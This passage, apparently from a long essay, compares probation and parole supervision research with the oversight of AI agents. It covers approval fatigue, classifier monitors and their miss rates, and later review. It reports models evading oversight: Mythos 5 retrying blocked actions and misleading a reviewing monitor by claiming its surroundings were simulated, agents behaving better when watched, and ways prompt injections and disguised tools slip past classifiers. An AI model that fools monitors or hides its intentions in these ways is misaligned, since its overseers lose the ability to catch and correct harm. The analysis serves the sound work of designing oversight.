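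The firm could wait another few weeks, but it can learn about ordinary mistakes faster by testing the agent on old orders. It takes 100 past paper and toner orders that the team hasn't used to adjust the agent, runs them in the sandbox, and compares the agent's choices with the correct ones. If the agent gets all 100 right, it has 130 clean runs, including the 30 from live work, and the bound falls to 2.3 percent. Many of the orders resemble one another, so the firm might cautiously treat the 130 runs as only 43 independent ones. The bound would then be 7 percent, still below 9 percent.

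The firm also has to test the limits that protect it from severe failures. Someone uses the agent's account to try to place an order for £201, buy from another supplier, send goods to a different address and change the supplier's bank details. The payment system should refuse every attempt. If it does, the agent can waste at most £200 a week, however badly it behaves.

The purchasing manager can then approve the move, after making sure that someone has time to review the orders every Friday. The written authorisation lists the model, instructions, products and supplier, and it lapses if the model or instructions change. Everything else the agent buys stays at stage 2, including the products in the other 160 drafts, where the employee found three errors.

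Some purchases may never qualify to go through without approval. If a made-to-order desk costs £300 and the firm can't return it, approving each order saves more than it costs whenever the agent's error rate is above about 0.4 percent. To show that the rate was lower, the firm would need about 675 orders with no errors, checked by a process that misses nothing, so a firm that buys ten desks a year should keep approving them.

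## How closely to watch, and which agents

Even after the firm lets the supplies agent buy paper and toner without approval, it has to decide how much of the agent's work to check. Someone could read every order, a sample, or only the orders that look odd. Probation and parole departments make the same choice about people, and several have let researchers test different levels of supervision by random assignment.

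### Watching high-risk people more closely

Philadelphia's probation department uses a statistical model to forecast who will commit a serious crime, such as murder or robbery, within two years. The model uses 48 predictors, including criminal record and neighbourhood. In 2010 and 2011, researchers took 832 men whom the model had newly classed as high-risk and randomly assigned 447 to intensive supervision and 385 to standard probation.

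The men under intensive supervision had to report to an office every week and take a drug test every month. Their officers were supposed to have no more than 50 cases each, visit homes monthly and pursue every breach of the rules, according to CrimeSolutions, a US government service that rates criminal justice programmes. Neither the men nor their officers knew they were part of a trial.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Impact of Intensive Supervision* (2017), Hyatt and Barnes found no difference in offending after a year, whether they looked at all crimes or only at violent ones. The other outcomes were worse under intensive supervision:

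| Within a year | Intensive supervision | Standard probation |
|---|---|---|
| Faced a new criminal charge | 40.5% | 41.6% |
| Absconded | 27.3% | 16.1% |
| Had a hearing for a technical violation | 29.0% | 12.4% |
| Spent time in the local jail | 67.6% | 55.3% |

Some of the extra absconding may reflect how the department counted it. The department counted a man as a possible absconder if he missed two scheduled meetings in a row without an excuse, which can happen within two weeks for someone who reports weekly but takes two months for someone who reports monthly.

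The result for new charges looks slightly worse in light of the jail figures. More of the closely watched men spent time in jail, so the group should have had somewhat fewer new charges even if watching had no other effect. Hyatt and Barnes also found that close supervision did not reveal crimes any sooner. But the groups were too small to rule out a modest benefit. The true effect on new charges could plausibly range from a fall of about 8 percentage points to a rise of about 6.

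RAND had reached much the same result twenty years earlier. In *Evaluating Intensive Supervision Probation/Parole*, Petersilia and Turner (1993) reported on programmes involving about 2,000 people at 14 sites in nine states, including the three Californian counties whose trial they had described separately. People under intensive supervision met an officer about six times a month on average, compared with fewer than twice a month for those under routine supervision. Within a year, police had arrested 37 percent of the intensive group and 33 percent of the routine group. Technical violations were also more common under intensive supervision (65 percent, compared with 38 percent), as were returns to prison (24 percent, compared with 15 percent). Dealing with these violations helped to raise the average cost per person to about $7,200, compared with about $4,700 under routine supervision.

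In Houston, parolees under intensive supervision were not significantly more likely to be arrested than those on ordinary parole. But 21 percent of them went back to prison for technical violations, compared with 4 percent of the others.

In interviews in Contra Costa County, California, people under extra supervision thought they were more likely to be caught breaking the rules than people on routine probation, and expected harsher punishment. Police still arrested about as many of them as people on routine probation, which suggests that the problem was not simply that people failed to notice the extra supervision. Petersilia and Turner also checked whether punishing technical violations might prevent crimes. In California and Texas, people who broke the conditions of their release were generally no more likely to be arrested for a new crime than people who kept them, so the violations were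 a poor warning sign.

This evidence calls for caution for two reasons. Closer supervision may uncover a larger share of crimes, which could hide a real fall in offending. The supervision was also less intensive than its name suggests. Petersilia and Turner estimate that each person had less than two hours of contact a month, and they don't rule out that much more contact would work better.

### Watching low-risk people less

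Philadelphia also tested the opposite change. Barnes, Ahlman and colleagues (2010), in *Low-intensity community supervision for low-risk offenders*, studied 1,559 people whom an earlier version of the model had classed as unlikely to commit a serious crime. They still averaged about 21 past charges each, and 29 percent had at some time been charged with a serious offence.

The department assigned 800 of them at random to two officers, who were to see each person every six months and phone them in between. The other 759 stayed with ordinary officers, whose policy was to see people about once a month. In practice, people in the ordinary group made only 4.5 office visits a year each, while those in the other group made 2.4.

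Over the next year, 16 percent of the people with less supervision and 15 percent of the others faced a new charge. For serious offences, the figures were 1.6 and 3.0 percent. Neither difference was statistically significant. The result is compatible with a rise in new charges of up to about 5 percentage points, so Barnes and colleagues conclude only that they found no evidence that the change was unsafe. The saving in officers' time was clearer, since each officer providing less supervision handled an average of 323 people instead of 135.

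The trial compared a little supervision with even less, so we can't infer from it what would happen if a department cut weekly meetings to two a year. As a safeguard, people under the lighter regime also went back to ordinary supervision if they were arrested for a new crime, much as a firm might demote an agent after a failure.

The way visits were run helps explain why a few extra ones made so little difference. A typical meeting lasted about 15 minutes and followed a checklist of questions on topics like housing and work. People could wait for hours beforehand, with almost nobody to talk to except other offenders.

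The two Philadelphia trials only partly support concentrating supervision on the people most likely to offend. Reducing supervision of low-risk people did no detectable harm, but supervising high-risk people more closely brought no detectable benefit. Before the second trial produced results, Barnes and colleagues had warned that a good forecast of who is dangerous is not evidence that any particular treatment will make them less so. Similarly, a firm may know exactly which of its agents' actions are risky and still waste time checking them if the checks don't prevent or correct anything.

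### Supervision that came with help

Some intensive programmes have done much better. New Jersey's parole authorities worried that several hundred high-risk parolees were getting too little help, so they set up a programme with closer supervision and more services. Each officer had 20 to 25 parolees, compared with 75 to 85 in ordinary parole.

Paparozzi and Gendreau (2005), in *An Intensive Supervision Program That Worked*, matched 240 parolees under intensive supervision with 240 on ordinary parole. Within a year, 19 percent of the intensive supervision group had a new conviction, compared with 48 percent of the others. The intensive supervision group had more revocations for technical violations (18 percent, compared with 11 percent), but so many fewer new convictions that its total revocation rate was still lower (38 percent, compared with 59 percent).

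The authorities did not allow random assignment, so unmeasured differences between the groups may explain part of the gap. The measured differences don't explain it, since people in the programme were slightly higher-risk. The extra technical revocations removed an additional 7 percent of the group from the community. Even if all of those people would otherwise have had a new conviction, that would explain only a quarter of the gap.

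The programme's parolees were more likely to receive help with problems that might lead them back to crime. About 42 percent had counselling for drug or alcohol misuse, compared with 26 percent of the others. For mental health counselling, the figures were 25 and 2 percent, and for education or job training, 35 and 17 percent. Employment was almost the same in the two groups. Recording that someone needs drug treatment is of little use if there is no place for them. Ordinary parole officers made more referrals to services, 698 compared with 396, but fewer of their parolees received the help.

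How officers used their authority also seemed to matter. Paparozzi and Gendreau gave the programme's 12 officers a questionnaire and sorted them into three groups of four:

| Officer's approach | Parolees revoked for a technical violation | Parolees with a new conviction |
|---|---|---|
| Mainly law enforcement | 42.5% | 16.2% |
| Balanced | 12.7% | 6.3% |
| Mainly social work | 5.4% | 32.3% |

The strict officers had fewer parolees with new convictions than the lenient ones, but they had also sent far more parolees back to prison for breaking rules. The balanced officers had the fewest parolees with new convictions, and they sent far fewer back to prison than the strict officers did. With only four officers in each group, the differences may be due in large part to the officers' personalities or the offices where they worked, and Paparozzi and Gendreau describe their measures as exploratory.

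A randomised trial in New York gives stronger evidence that supervision combined with support can work. The Harlem reentry court supervises parolees in their own neighbourhood and uses a tested questionnaire to assess each person's risks and needs. According to the Center for Justice Innovation, it reduced reconvictions by 22 percent over 18 months, and those for felonies, the more serious crimes, by 60 percent. Revocations fell by 45 percent, whereas they had risen in RAND's trials. Parolees in the programme were also more likely to be working or studying, and had a better opinion of their parole officers.

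Smaller caseloads may also help when an agency already bases its supervision on research about what works. *Testing Probation Outcomes in an Evidence-Based Practice Setting* studied one such agency and concluded that smaller caseloads there "probably reduce criminal recidivism" and probably don't increase technical revocations.

None of these studies separates the effect of help from the effect of supervision. In RAND's programmes in California and Texas, people who took part in more counselling, work and other services had recidivism rates 10 to 20 percent lower, but they may have been more motivated to begin with. Still, the contrast with Philadelphia is hard to dismiss, because programmes that mostly added meetings, drug tests and punishments did not reduce crime, while some that also dealt with people's problems did.

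The people who review an agent's work can deal with the causes of its mistakes, which takes the place of counselling. When the supplies agent orders the wrong pack sizes, an employee may be able to stop the mistakes by rewriting the instruction. If the employee only records them, the result is like Houston's programme, with many recorded violations and no improvement. A fault report that nobody acts on is like one of New Jersey's unused referrals.

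### Electronic tags

An electronic tag, worn on the ankle or wrist, lets the authorities check where a person is. It can replace time in prison, or it can be an extra condition for someone who would have been free anyway. The evidence is much better for using it in place of prison.

Judges in the Argentine province of Buenos Aires could send people awaiting trial home with an electronic tag instead of keeping them in prison. A lottery decided which judge was on duty when the police brought someone in, and two-thirds of judges never used tags. *Criminal Recidivism after Prison and Electronic Monitoring* (Di Tella and Schargrodsky, 2013) could therefore compare similar people who happened to get judges with different attitudes to tagging.

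For an average of almost three years after release, Di Tella and Schargrodsky followed 386 people who had worn tags and 1,140 similar people who had been in prison. About 13 percent of the tagged group and 22 percent of the prison group returned to prison for a new crime. Using the lottery to remove selection effects, they estimate that tagging reduced returns by 11 to 16 percentage points, though some of their additional checks gave less certain results. More than half of those with tags stood accused of aggravated robbery. The scheme provided no drug treatment or job training, so the benefit probably came from avoiding prison. This fits with the French study, in which tagging people at home instead of imprisoning them reduced reconvictions.

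The province nevertheless suspended the scheme in 2008, after a tagged man with a previous conviction involving a triple murder went on a killing spree. The study's data end in 2007, before the suspension. But a programme can improve the average outcome and still allow a catastrophe, because a tag shows the authorities where someone is without physically restraining him.

Results are less consistent when we combine both uses. An early version of *A systematic review of the effectiveness of the electronic monitoring of offenders*, by Belur, Thornton and colleagues, combined the 17 studies that had enough information and found no significant effect. Four found significantly less reoffending, two found significantly more, and the rest found no significant difference, according to the College of Policing's *Electronic monitoring of offenders*. But the three studies in which tags replaced prison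 together showed a significant reduction, as did three studies of sex offenders.

Adding electronic tags to other supervision has had mixed results. *Intensive Supervision for High-Risk Probationers* (Petersilia and Turner, 1990) describes a Los Angeles trial in which one group had round-the-clock monitoring on top of intensive probation. The monitoring did not reduce arrests, but the trial had only 152 people in three groups, so it could have missed a benefit.

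A recent British scheme looks more promising. Since April 2021, some people convicted of burglary, theft or robbery have had to wear a satellite tag for up to a year after leaving prison in parts of England and Wales, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Impact evaluation of the acquisitive crime electronic monitoring project*. Staff compare their movements with the locations of recent unsolved crimes and pass any matches to the police. Among men in the scheme, 26.2 percent reoffended within a year, compared with an expected 33.2 percent without it, according to Nation.Cymru's *GPS tagging of criminals led to drop in reoffending rate, study suggests* (2025).

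People were not randomly assigned to the British scheme, and the Ministry of Justice warns that its records may contain errors. But matching movements to crimes should help the police catch more offenders, which would raise recorded reoffending, so a fall is stronger evidence that the scheme works. Tagging also poses a more specific threat than an office visit does, because a burglar knows the tag may show that he was at the house he burgled.

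A firm should make the same distinction when it judges a monitor for its agents. If the monitor allows an agent to leave the sandbox sooner, the firm should weigh the value of the extra work against the harm from anything the monitor misses. If the agent is already working outside, the firm should weigh the monitor's cost against the failures it prevents. The benefit of avoiding prison itself doesn't carry over to agents.

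### Watching and blocking

A probation officer who meets someone on Tuesday can't stop him from robbing a shop on Saturday. The officer can only try to deter him with the threat of punishment, or try to notice a problem early enough to act. The trials cast doubt on deterrence, at least at the levels of supervision that departments have tried.

Deterrence is even less promising for agents, because many of them don't remember being demoted. Logging every action of the supplies agent doesn't stop it from sending a careless email, and by the time someone reads the log on Friday, the email has already gone out. The disappointing results of intensive supervision are therefore a fair warning to a company that relies on logs and later review to make its agents behave.

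They are much less informative about a monitor that can block an action. If the monitor recognises a payment to a fraudster and stops it, the firm keeps its money whether or not the agent knew the monitor was there. The closest equivalent in criminal justice is a locked door, whose effectiveness can't be judged from the results of weekly meetings with a probation officer.

Later review can still be useful for agents, for two reasons that apply less to people. A reviewer who finds a fault in one copy of an agent may be able to correct it in every copy. Some actions also remain reversible for a while. If a supplier dispatches orders at five o'clock, the firm can cancel a mistaken order when it checks at four, but can only start a return if it checks the next morning. The firm should schedule reviews according to how long each kind of mistake stays reversible.

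An agent might also behave better when it sees signs that someone is watching, as some models may do in tests. The firm might then wrongly assume that the actions it didn't check were as good as the ones it did.

Philadelphia's model ranked people, but copies of the same agent are so alike that it usually makes more sense to rank their actions. An agent that can only read the stock list needs little checking, however many copies the firm runs, while one that can write to suppliers needs more. A firm should also check an agent more closely just after changing its model or instructions.

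### Spreading two hours of checking

Suppose the firm has two hours a week of an employee's time to check what the supplies agent does before it takes effect. The employee costs £20 an hour. For simplicity, assume that a check catches every mistake. The firm has estimated how often each kind of action goes wrong and what a mistake would cost:

| Action | Number a week | Time to check one | Average loss a check prevents | Loss prevented per hour of checking |
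|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat order | 20 | 3 minutes | £0.30 (2% of £15) | £6 |
| Order for an unfamiliar product | 5 | 3 minutes | £3 (10% of £30) | £60 |
| Email to a supplier | 15 | 4 minutes | £5 (1% of £500) | £75 |
| Request to a web page | 600 | 30 seconds | £0.05 (1 in 100,000 of £5,000) | £6 |

Checking everything would take more than seven hours. If the employee spread the two hours evenly, they could check about 28 percent of each kind of action and prevent losses averaging £35 a week. Their time costs £40, so the firm would lose money.

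The firm would do much better to check all the emails, which takes an hour, and all five unfamiliar orders, which takes another 15 minutes. Those 75 minutes cost £25 and prevent an average loss of £90. The firm saves more by checking only the few actions where a mistake is likely or expensive.

Spending the remaining 45 minutes on more repeat orders would cost £15 and prevent only £4.50 of losses. The employee should still check five of them each week, chosen at random, in case the estimates are wrong or the agent gets worse. If the error rate rose from 2 to 10 percent, four weeks of these checks would have an 88 percent chance of including at least one mistake. Choosing at random also makes it harder for anyone to exploit the kind of order the firm checks least.

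That leaves half an hour for correcting the causes of mistakes. If rewriting an instruction halved the error rate among the 15 repeat orders that nobody checks, the firm would save about £2.25 a week. The half-hour costs £10, so it would pay for itself within five weeks, and the saving would continue until something changed.

The employee shouldn't spend any of this time checking web requests, because a program that blocks unapproved addresses can check all 600 before any information leaves the firm.

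If the estimates are wrong, the allocation may be wrong too. If 1 email in 500 contained an expensive mistake, instead of 1 in 100, an hour spent checking emails would prevent only £15 of losses, less than the employee's time costs. The firm should count the mistakes each kind of check finds and recalculate the allocation every few months. A few clean weeks can't rule out rare, severe mistakes, so the firm should be slower to reduce checks for those than for common, cheap ones.

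## Human approval and automatic monitors

Checks miss some mistakes, although the plan for spreading two hours of checking assumed that they catch every one. An employee who approves one request after another loses concentration, and a monitor misses some harmful actions and stops some harmless ones. Anthropic and OpenAI published figures in 2026 that show how large these errors can be.

### What people approve

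Claude Code used to ask most users for approval before it ran a command or changed a file. Users accepted 93 percent of these requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. A later Anthropic post, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), puts the figure at 97 percent. Most of the requests were probably for routine commands, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users were careless. A perfect reviewer would also approve 97 percent of requests if 97 percent were harmless.

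Users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude presents for whole tasks, a much higher rate than for single requests. Anthropic thinks this is because people consider plans but approve single requests with little thought. That may be right, although users can also reject a safe plan because they prefer another approach.

Many users avoid approval requests. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a standing rule that let some commands run without approval, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with approval switched off. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizable minority of OpenAI's own staff let the company's coding agent, Codex, run any command beginning with "python" without approval,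 which in effect lets it run any program it can write in that language. A firm that requires approval for everything can therefore end up with less supervision than one that rarely asks for it.

### Learning what to check, or no longer checking

In Anthropic's usage study, experienced users turned on full automatic approval about twice as often as new users, but also interrupted the agent more often. Anthropic thinks these users have learned to step in when it matters. Consistent with this, Anthropic's own staff intervened less often between August and December 2025 (3.3 times per session, down from 5.4), while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

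A less favorable interpretation is that people stop checking what the agent does, and the interruptions don't rule this out. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32 percent), followed by cases where the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17 percent). People who interrupt for these reasons are paying attention to whether the work is useful, but may not notice if it is dangerous.

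*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) looked for the same change among 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. The reviewers approved 28 percent of the agents' proposed changes in the first tenth of their reviews and 42 percent in the last tenth. The number of comments they left on specific lines of code per review fell by 22 percent. The proposed changes had not become shorter, and approval of changes written by people fell over the same months.

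Yu and colleagues think habit explains the rise in approvals better than earned trust, because reviewers whose approvals rose tended to be the ones who commented less. But better code would also produce more approvals and fewer comments, since a comment often records a problem that the reviewer found. The agents received updates during the study, so their code may have improved, but the researchers had no direct measure of its quality.

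Planted errors could separate the two explanations. Someone who has learned what to check will approve trivial requests but still stop a serious one, while someone who has stopped checking will approve both. In a similar test with 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic changed the text of one approval request to a clearly dangerous command partway through a coding session. 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

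The result supports the view that people stop checking, at least when they face a long run of small requests. However, the testers had less reason to be careful than most users because they weren't working on their own projects. Those who got through 50 requests may also have clicked faster from the start. A single session can't show what someone learns over 750 sessions.

The supplies firm could test its own reviewer more directly by planting both trivial and serious errors at random times in the first month and again in the sixth. If the reviewer catches fewer trivial errors in the sixth month but just as many serious ones, they have learned to focus on what matters. Someone else should also check a sample of the approved orders to find out whether the agent has improved.

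The difference between plans and single requests also suggests having the agent seek approval for larger pieces of work. On Monday the agent could list everything it intends to buy that week, with last month's quantities alongside and unfamiliar products at the top. An employee is more likely to notice 40 boxes of paper on that list than in the nineteenth request of the day. The payment system would have to refuse anything not on the approved list, since an agent can depart from a plan.

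### Fixed rules

The simplest monitor is a fixed rule, such as an allowlist or a spending limit. Claude Code always allows actions that can't change anything, such as searching files. It also always allows edits inside the project's folder, which programmers can review and reverse. Codex works in a sandbox and needs approval only for actions that cross its boundary. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate OpenAI's internal use with a snapshot in which 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox, so only 720 needed a decision.

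A fixed rule gives the same result every time, whatever an agent argues. But it doesn't account for the agent's reasons, and whoever wrote it may have put the boundary in the wrong place. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code deliberately ambiguous tasks and examined 253 actions that changed something. More than a third were file edits inside the project, which Claude Code allows without further checks. When the usual command for a job wasn't available, the agent often got the same result by editing a file.

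### Classifiers that block

When fixed rules don't decide whether to allow an action, a classifier, a program that judges whether actions are acceptable, can check it before it runs. In Claude Code's auto mode, the classifier is an AI model that handles approvals in place of the user. A quick filter, instructed to err towards blocking, checks each action first. If the filter flags an action, the model reviews it again, reasoning step by step.

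Adding the second check to the classifier's quick filter cut the share of ordinary actions wrongly blocked from 8.5 to 0.4 percent, but raised the share of dangerous actions missed from 6.6 to 17 percent. Anthropic tested it on only 52 real dangerous actions, so the true miss rate with both steps could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 percent.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user might ask the agent to tidy up a proposed code change, and the agent might overwrite the project's history. An employee at the supplies firm who wrote "sort out the toner" would likewise leave it unclear how much the agent could spend.

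The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's reasoning or the pages and files the agent has read. This prevents the agent from persuading the classifier to make a bad decision, and it keeps instructions hidden in a web page from reaching the classifier. A separate program scans what the agent reads for such instructions and adds a warning if it finds any.

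When the classifier blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and can try something safer. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the decision goes to a person. OpenAI's Auto-review works similarly, and Codex finds an acceptable alternative after more than half of Auto-review's refusals. OpenAI describes Auto-review as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because it changes who reviews a request without changing which requests need review.

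Error rates depend heavily on the test:

| Monitor | Test | Missed | Wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code's classifier | Real cases of agents overreaching, and ordinary work | 17% | 0.4% |
| Claude Code's classifier | Artificial attempts to leak data | 5.7% | Not reported |
| Claude Code's classifier | The dangerous commands shown to paid testers | 11% | Not reported |
| Claude Code's classifier | Apollo Research's artificial attacks, after improvements | 7% | Not reported |
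| Claude Code's classifier | Deliberately ambiguous tasks | 70% | 32% |
| OpenAI's Auto-review | Artificial cases of agents overreaching | 9.7% | Not reported |
| OpenAI's Auto-review | Prompt injections meant to run code or leak data | 0.7% | Not reported |

The ambiguous tasks come from Ji and colleagues. In these tasks, the user's aim was clear, but not how far the agent could go to achieve it. The 70 percent covers only actions that the classifier examined. If the file edits it never examined are included, 81 percent of the actions that went too far got through. Ji and colleagues do not think their result contradicts Anthropic's 17 percent, because the tasks were so different. A firm should therefore not assume that a published miss rate applies to its own workload.

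Anthropic also reports that Trajectory Labs, an outside tester it commissioned, tried 72 prompt injections ten times each against the three Claude models running in auto mode, and none succeeded. If the 720 attempts were independent, the rule of three would put the success rate below about 0.4 percent, but treating only the 72 scenarios as independent raises the bound to about 4 percent. The test also provides little evidence about the classifier, because even without it the attacks succeeded only 0.09 percent of the time against Anthropic's latest models.

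Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, accepts that approval fatigue is real and that auto mode is better than constantly clicking to approve actions. But he wants more independent confirmation, and he doubts that any classifier could stop one kind of attack. A software package might come with instructions to fetch some files with a particular tool before running its tests. The command looks routine, but the tool steals data.

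### People and classifiers compared

The classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands that Anthropic showed its testers, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers stopped only 6 that the classifier had allowed. Using both would have raised the share stopped from 89.0 to 89.6 percent, which suggests that adding a tired person to a working classifier provides almost no extra protection.

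But classifiers recognise clearly dangerous commands most easily. A person may do better when the danger depends on something nobody wrote down. If the supplies firm is moving offices in May, an employee, unlike a classifier, will know that 80 new desks should go to the new address. Human approval is most useful for this kind of judgement, provided requests are rare enough that the employee reads them.

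Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3 percent of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the test with planted commands, because users were not randomly assigned to a mode and the comparison left out sessions that the safety systems never flagged.

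### Reviewing the record afterwards

A monitor can also read the record after the agent has acted. It is too late to prevent the action, but the monitor can take longer, consider many actions together and read the agent's written reasoning. Anthropic tested this kind of review, along with several kinds of blocking, on the first three incidents it had disclosed:

| Monitor | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Research model |
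|---|---|---|---|
| Live blocking, built after the incidents | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| Hacking filters on released models | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Claude Code's classifier | Blocked 66% of actions | Blocked 55% | Blocked 7% |
| Later review of actions and reasoning | Flagged about 1% of actions | Flagged about 50% during the attack | Flagged, once the model had noticed the harm and written about it |

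The live blocking, which stops an escape attempt before the action runs, did best, but Anthropic built it knowing what had gone wrong. The instructions alone triggered the hacking filters because they described an offensive hacking exercise, so the filters would have blocked the legitimate test too.

Anthropic counts the Claude Code classifier as successful in two of the three cases. In a small number of replays, Opus 4.7 generally left the real company alone after a block, while Mythos 5 often tried similar actions and was blocked again. The classifier did poorly with the research model, perhaps because the classifier's instructions told it to allow intended hacking exercises and the run looked like one. An agent blocked on 7 percent of its actions would take about 290 actions to reach the limit of twenty blocks, and could do a lot of damage before then.

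The later review missed the most serious incident because Mythos 5 kept writing that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor accepted this claim. When Anthropic removed the model's reasoning and left only the instructions, actions and results, the monitor flagged about 50 percent of the actions instead of 1 percent.

A monitor sometimes needs to read an agent's reasoning. In the research model's case, the monitor flagged nothing when it had only the actions, because the harm was hard to recognise without the model's own account of it. It seems safer to run one monitor on the actions alone and another on the actions and reasoning together, and to investigate if either flags something, though this produces more false alarms. The reasoning also has to stay candid, and Anthropic tries not to train on it because that might teach a model to hide what it is thinking.

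### A hundred false alarms for each real one

Even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms when harmful actions are rare. Take a company whose agents perform 10,000 actions a day, one of them harmful, with a monitor that catches 95 percent of harmful actions and wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless ones. On an average day:

- real alarms = 1 × 0.95 = 0.95
- false alarms = 9,999 × 0.01 ≈ 100

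That is about 105 false alarms for each real one, so less than 1 percent of alarms are real. If a person needs five minutes to investigate each alarm, the company would have to employ someone for more than eight hours a day to find roughly one harmful action.

The table compares this monitor with three others under the same assumptions. Two use the error rates for Claude Code's classifier. The last adds a second filter that discards 95 percent of alarms but also loses one real alarm in five.

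| Monitor | False alarms a day | Time to investigate them | Harmful actions missed in 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick filter alone (8.5% false, 6.6% missed) | 850 | 71 hours | 7 |
| The monitor above (1% false, 5% missed) | 100 | 8 hours | 5 |
| Quick filter and second look (0.4% false, 17% missed) | 40 | 3 hours | 17 |
| The monitor above, with a second filter | 5 | 25 minutes | 24 |

In an April 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that one of its monitors flagged about 1 percent of the internal traffic it read, and that a second stage filtered out 95 percent of those flags. Researchers then read about 50 records a week. When Anthropic inserted five records of staged misconduct into a day's traffic, the second stage passed on four. In real use, the second stage did not pass on two incidents in which a model had accidentally deleted large numbers of computing jobs, though the first stage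 had flagged both.

Another way to limit the work is to monitor only a sample. According to Anthropic's August risk report, as cited by the blog ai.rud.is (2026), a monitor that reads both what the model received and what it wrote covered 25 percent of consequential actions in the company's common coding tools, but only 0.2 percent of other internal traffic involving tools. At 25 percent, an agent that did one harmful thing would have a 75 percent chance of escaping this monitor, while one that did ten would have about a 6 percent chance. Sampling is therefore much better at finding a persistent problem than a single disaster. Anthropic has since extended its later review to most of its other internal agents.

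These calculations assume that whoever investigates an alarm recognises a real one, but they may not after a hundred false alarms. If they recognise half of the real alarms, the monitor that catches 95 percent of harmful actions leads to a response to fewer than 48 percent of them. Anthropic had this problem when reviewers of its training environments dismissed some correct warnings as false alarms and let flawed environments stay in use. A company can measure how often its reviewers dismiss real alarms by planting a few realistic ones each month.

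Fixed rules reduce false alarms without making the monitor less sensitive. In OpenAI's snapshot, only the 720 actions that crossed the sandbox's boundary went to Auto-review. It refused 7, and Codex found an alternative in 4 of those cases, so a person had to deal with the other 3. However, nobody reviews harm done inside the boundary.

The supplies agent performs only about 640 actions a week, including web requests, so the firm has enough staff to review the alarms. At the same error rates, the firm would get about six false alarms a week and one harmful action every four months. The employee would have dismissed about a hundred false alarms by the time a real one arrived. If a fixed rule handled the 600 web requests, the monitor would judge only 40 actions a week and raise a false alarm about once every two and a half weeks, so the employee could give each one proper attention.

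### When to block and when to flag

The cost of a false alarm depends on whether the monitor sends the action to a person for review or blocks it. Five minutes of an employee's time at £20 an hour costs £1.67, so finding one harmful action through review costs nearly £180 with the monitor in the example. If the monitor blocks the action and the agent tries again, the wasted computing and delay might cost 20 pence, which comes to about £21 for each harmful action stopped.

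It isn't worth flagging a wrong toner order that costs £15 to return. It may be worth flagging a £2,000 furniture order that the firm can still cancel, but the monitor has to block leaks and payments to fraudsters. The firm should be more careful about automatic blocks where a delay is expensive.

In the sandbox, the monitor should block the agent's first attempt to get out and end the run, because a false alarm only means repeating a test. At stage 1, the allowlist does most of the blocking, and a person can check the agent's answers later.

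In stage 2, the firm can test a monitor before depending on it. An employee already approves every order and email, so the monitor can run silently and record what it would have blocked. The firm then compares that record with the employee's corrections and the planted errors. The employee shouldn't see the monitor's results, because they might start to rely on them. Two hundred drafts would be enough to reveal a monitor that wrongly blocks 10 percent of good orders, but far too few to measure how often it misses rare problems.

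At stage 3, the payment system blocks anything over the limits, and the monitor can flag unusual orders for someone to check before dispatch. At stage 4, the classifier should examine consequential actions before the employee does. It can refuse the plainly dangerous ones, so the employee has more time for the doubtful ones.

At stage 5, nobody approves actions in advance, so the classifier has to block irreversible ones by itself and pass repeated blocks to a person. Neither developer claims this is enough when the stakes are high. Anthropic still recommends that people review important changes to live systems themselves. Trębacz and colleagues warn that Auto-review does not guarantee security, and that a model hiding its intentions could make a harmful request look harmless. The firm therefore still needs its technical limits.

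## Responding when an agent breaks a rule

When a monitor stops the supplies agent from emailing the firm's prices to a stranger, the firm still has to decide what to do with the agent. It could let the agent carry on, take away its email account or switch it off. Probation officers face a similar choice when someone fails a drug test, and researchers have run a large trial of one policy, punishing every breach quickly but mildly.

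### Swift, certain and mild

Judge Steven Alm started Hawaii's Opportunity Probation with Enforcement, or HOPE, in 2004. Under ordinary probation, officers often tolerated several breaches and then sought a long prison term for the next one, so probationers could reasonably conclude that the rules didn't matter or that punishment depended on luck. Under HOPE, a judge warns each probationer in court that every breach will have a consequence. Probationers take frequent random drug tests, and anyone who fails a test or misses an appointment is supposed to see the judge within days. They usually spend a few days in jail and then return to probation. The judge orders treatment for people who keep failing.

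A 2009 study of HOPE by Angela Hawken and Mark Kleiman, who later proposed graduated reintegration, found that after a year the share of probationers arrested again was 26 percentage points lower than under ordinary probation, and the share failing drug tests was 33 points lower (Lattimore, Dawes and colleagues, 2018, *Evaluation of the Honest Opportunity Probation with Enforcement Demonstration Field Experiment*). By January 2015, 28 American states had similar programmes. But in a longer follow-up, 42 percent of HOPE probationers had faced a new charge, compared with 47 percent of those on ordinary probation, a difference that could be due to chance. HOPE probationers were still much less likely to have their probation revoked (13 percent, compared with 27 percent).

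Lattimore and colleagues then tested whether HOPE would work elsewhere. Four counties, in Arkansas, Massachusetts, Oregon and Texas, copied the programme with federal money and coaching. The researchers randomly assigned 1,504 probationers to HOPE or to ordinary probation:

| Outcome | HOPE | Ordinary probation |
|---|---|---|
| New arrest | 40% | 44% |
| New conviction | 28% | 26% |
| Probation revoked | 25% | 22% |
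| At least one violation | 89% | 82% |
| Missed a visit to the probation officer | 30% | 44% |
| Spent time in jail | 82% | 56% |
| Average days in jail | 47 | 33 |
| Average cost over two years (625 people) | $14,735 | $11,413 |

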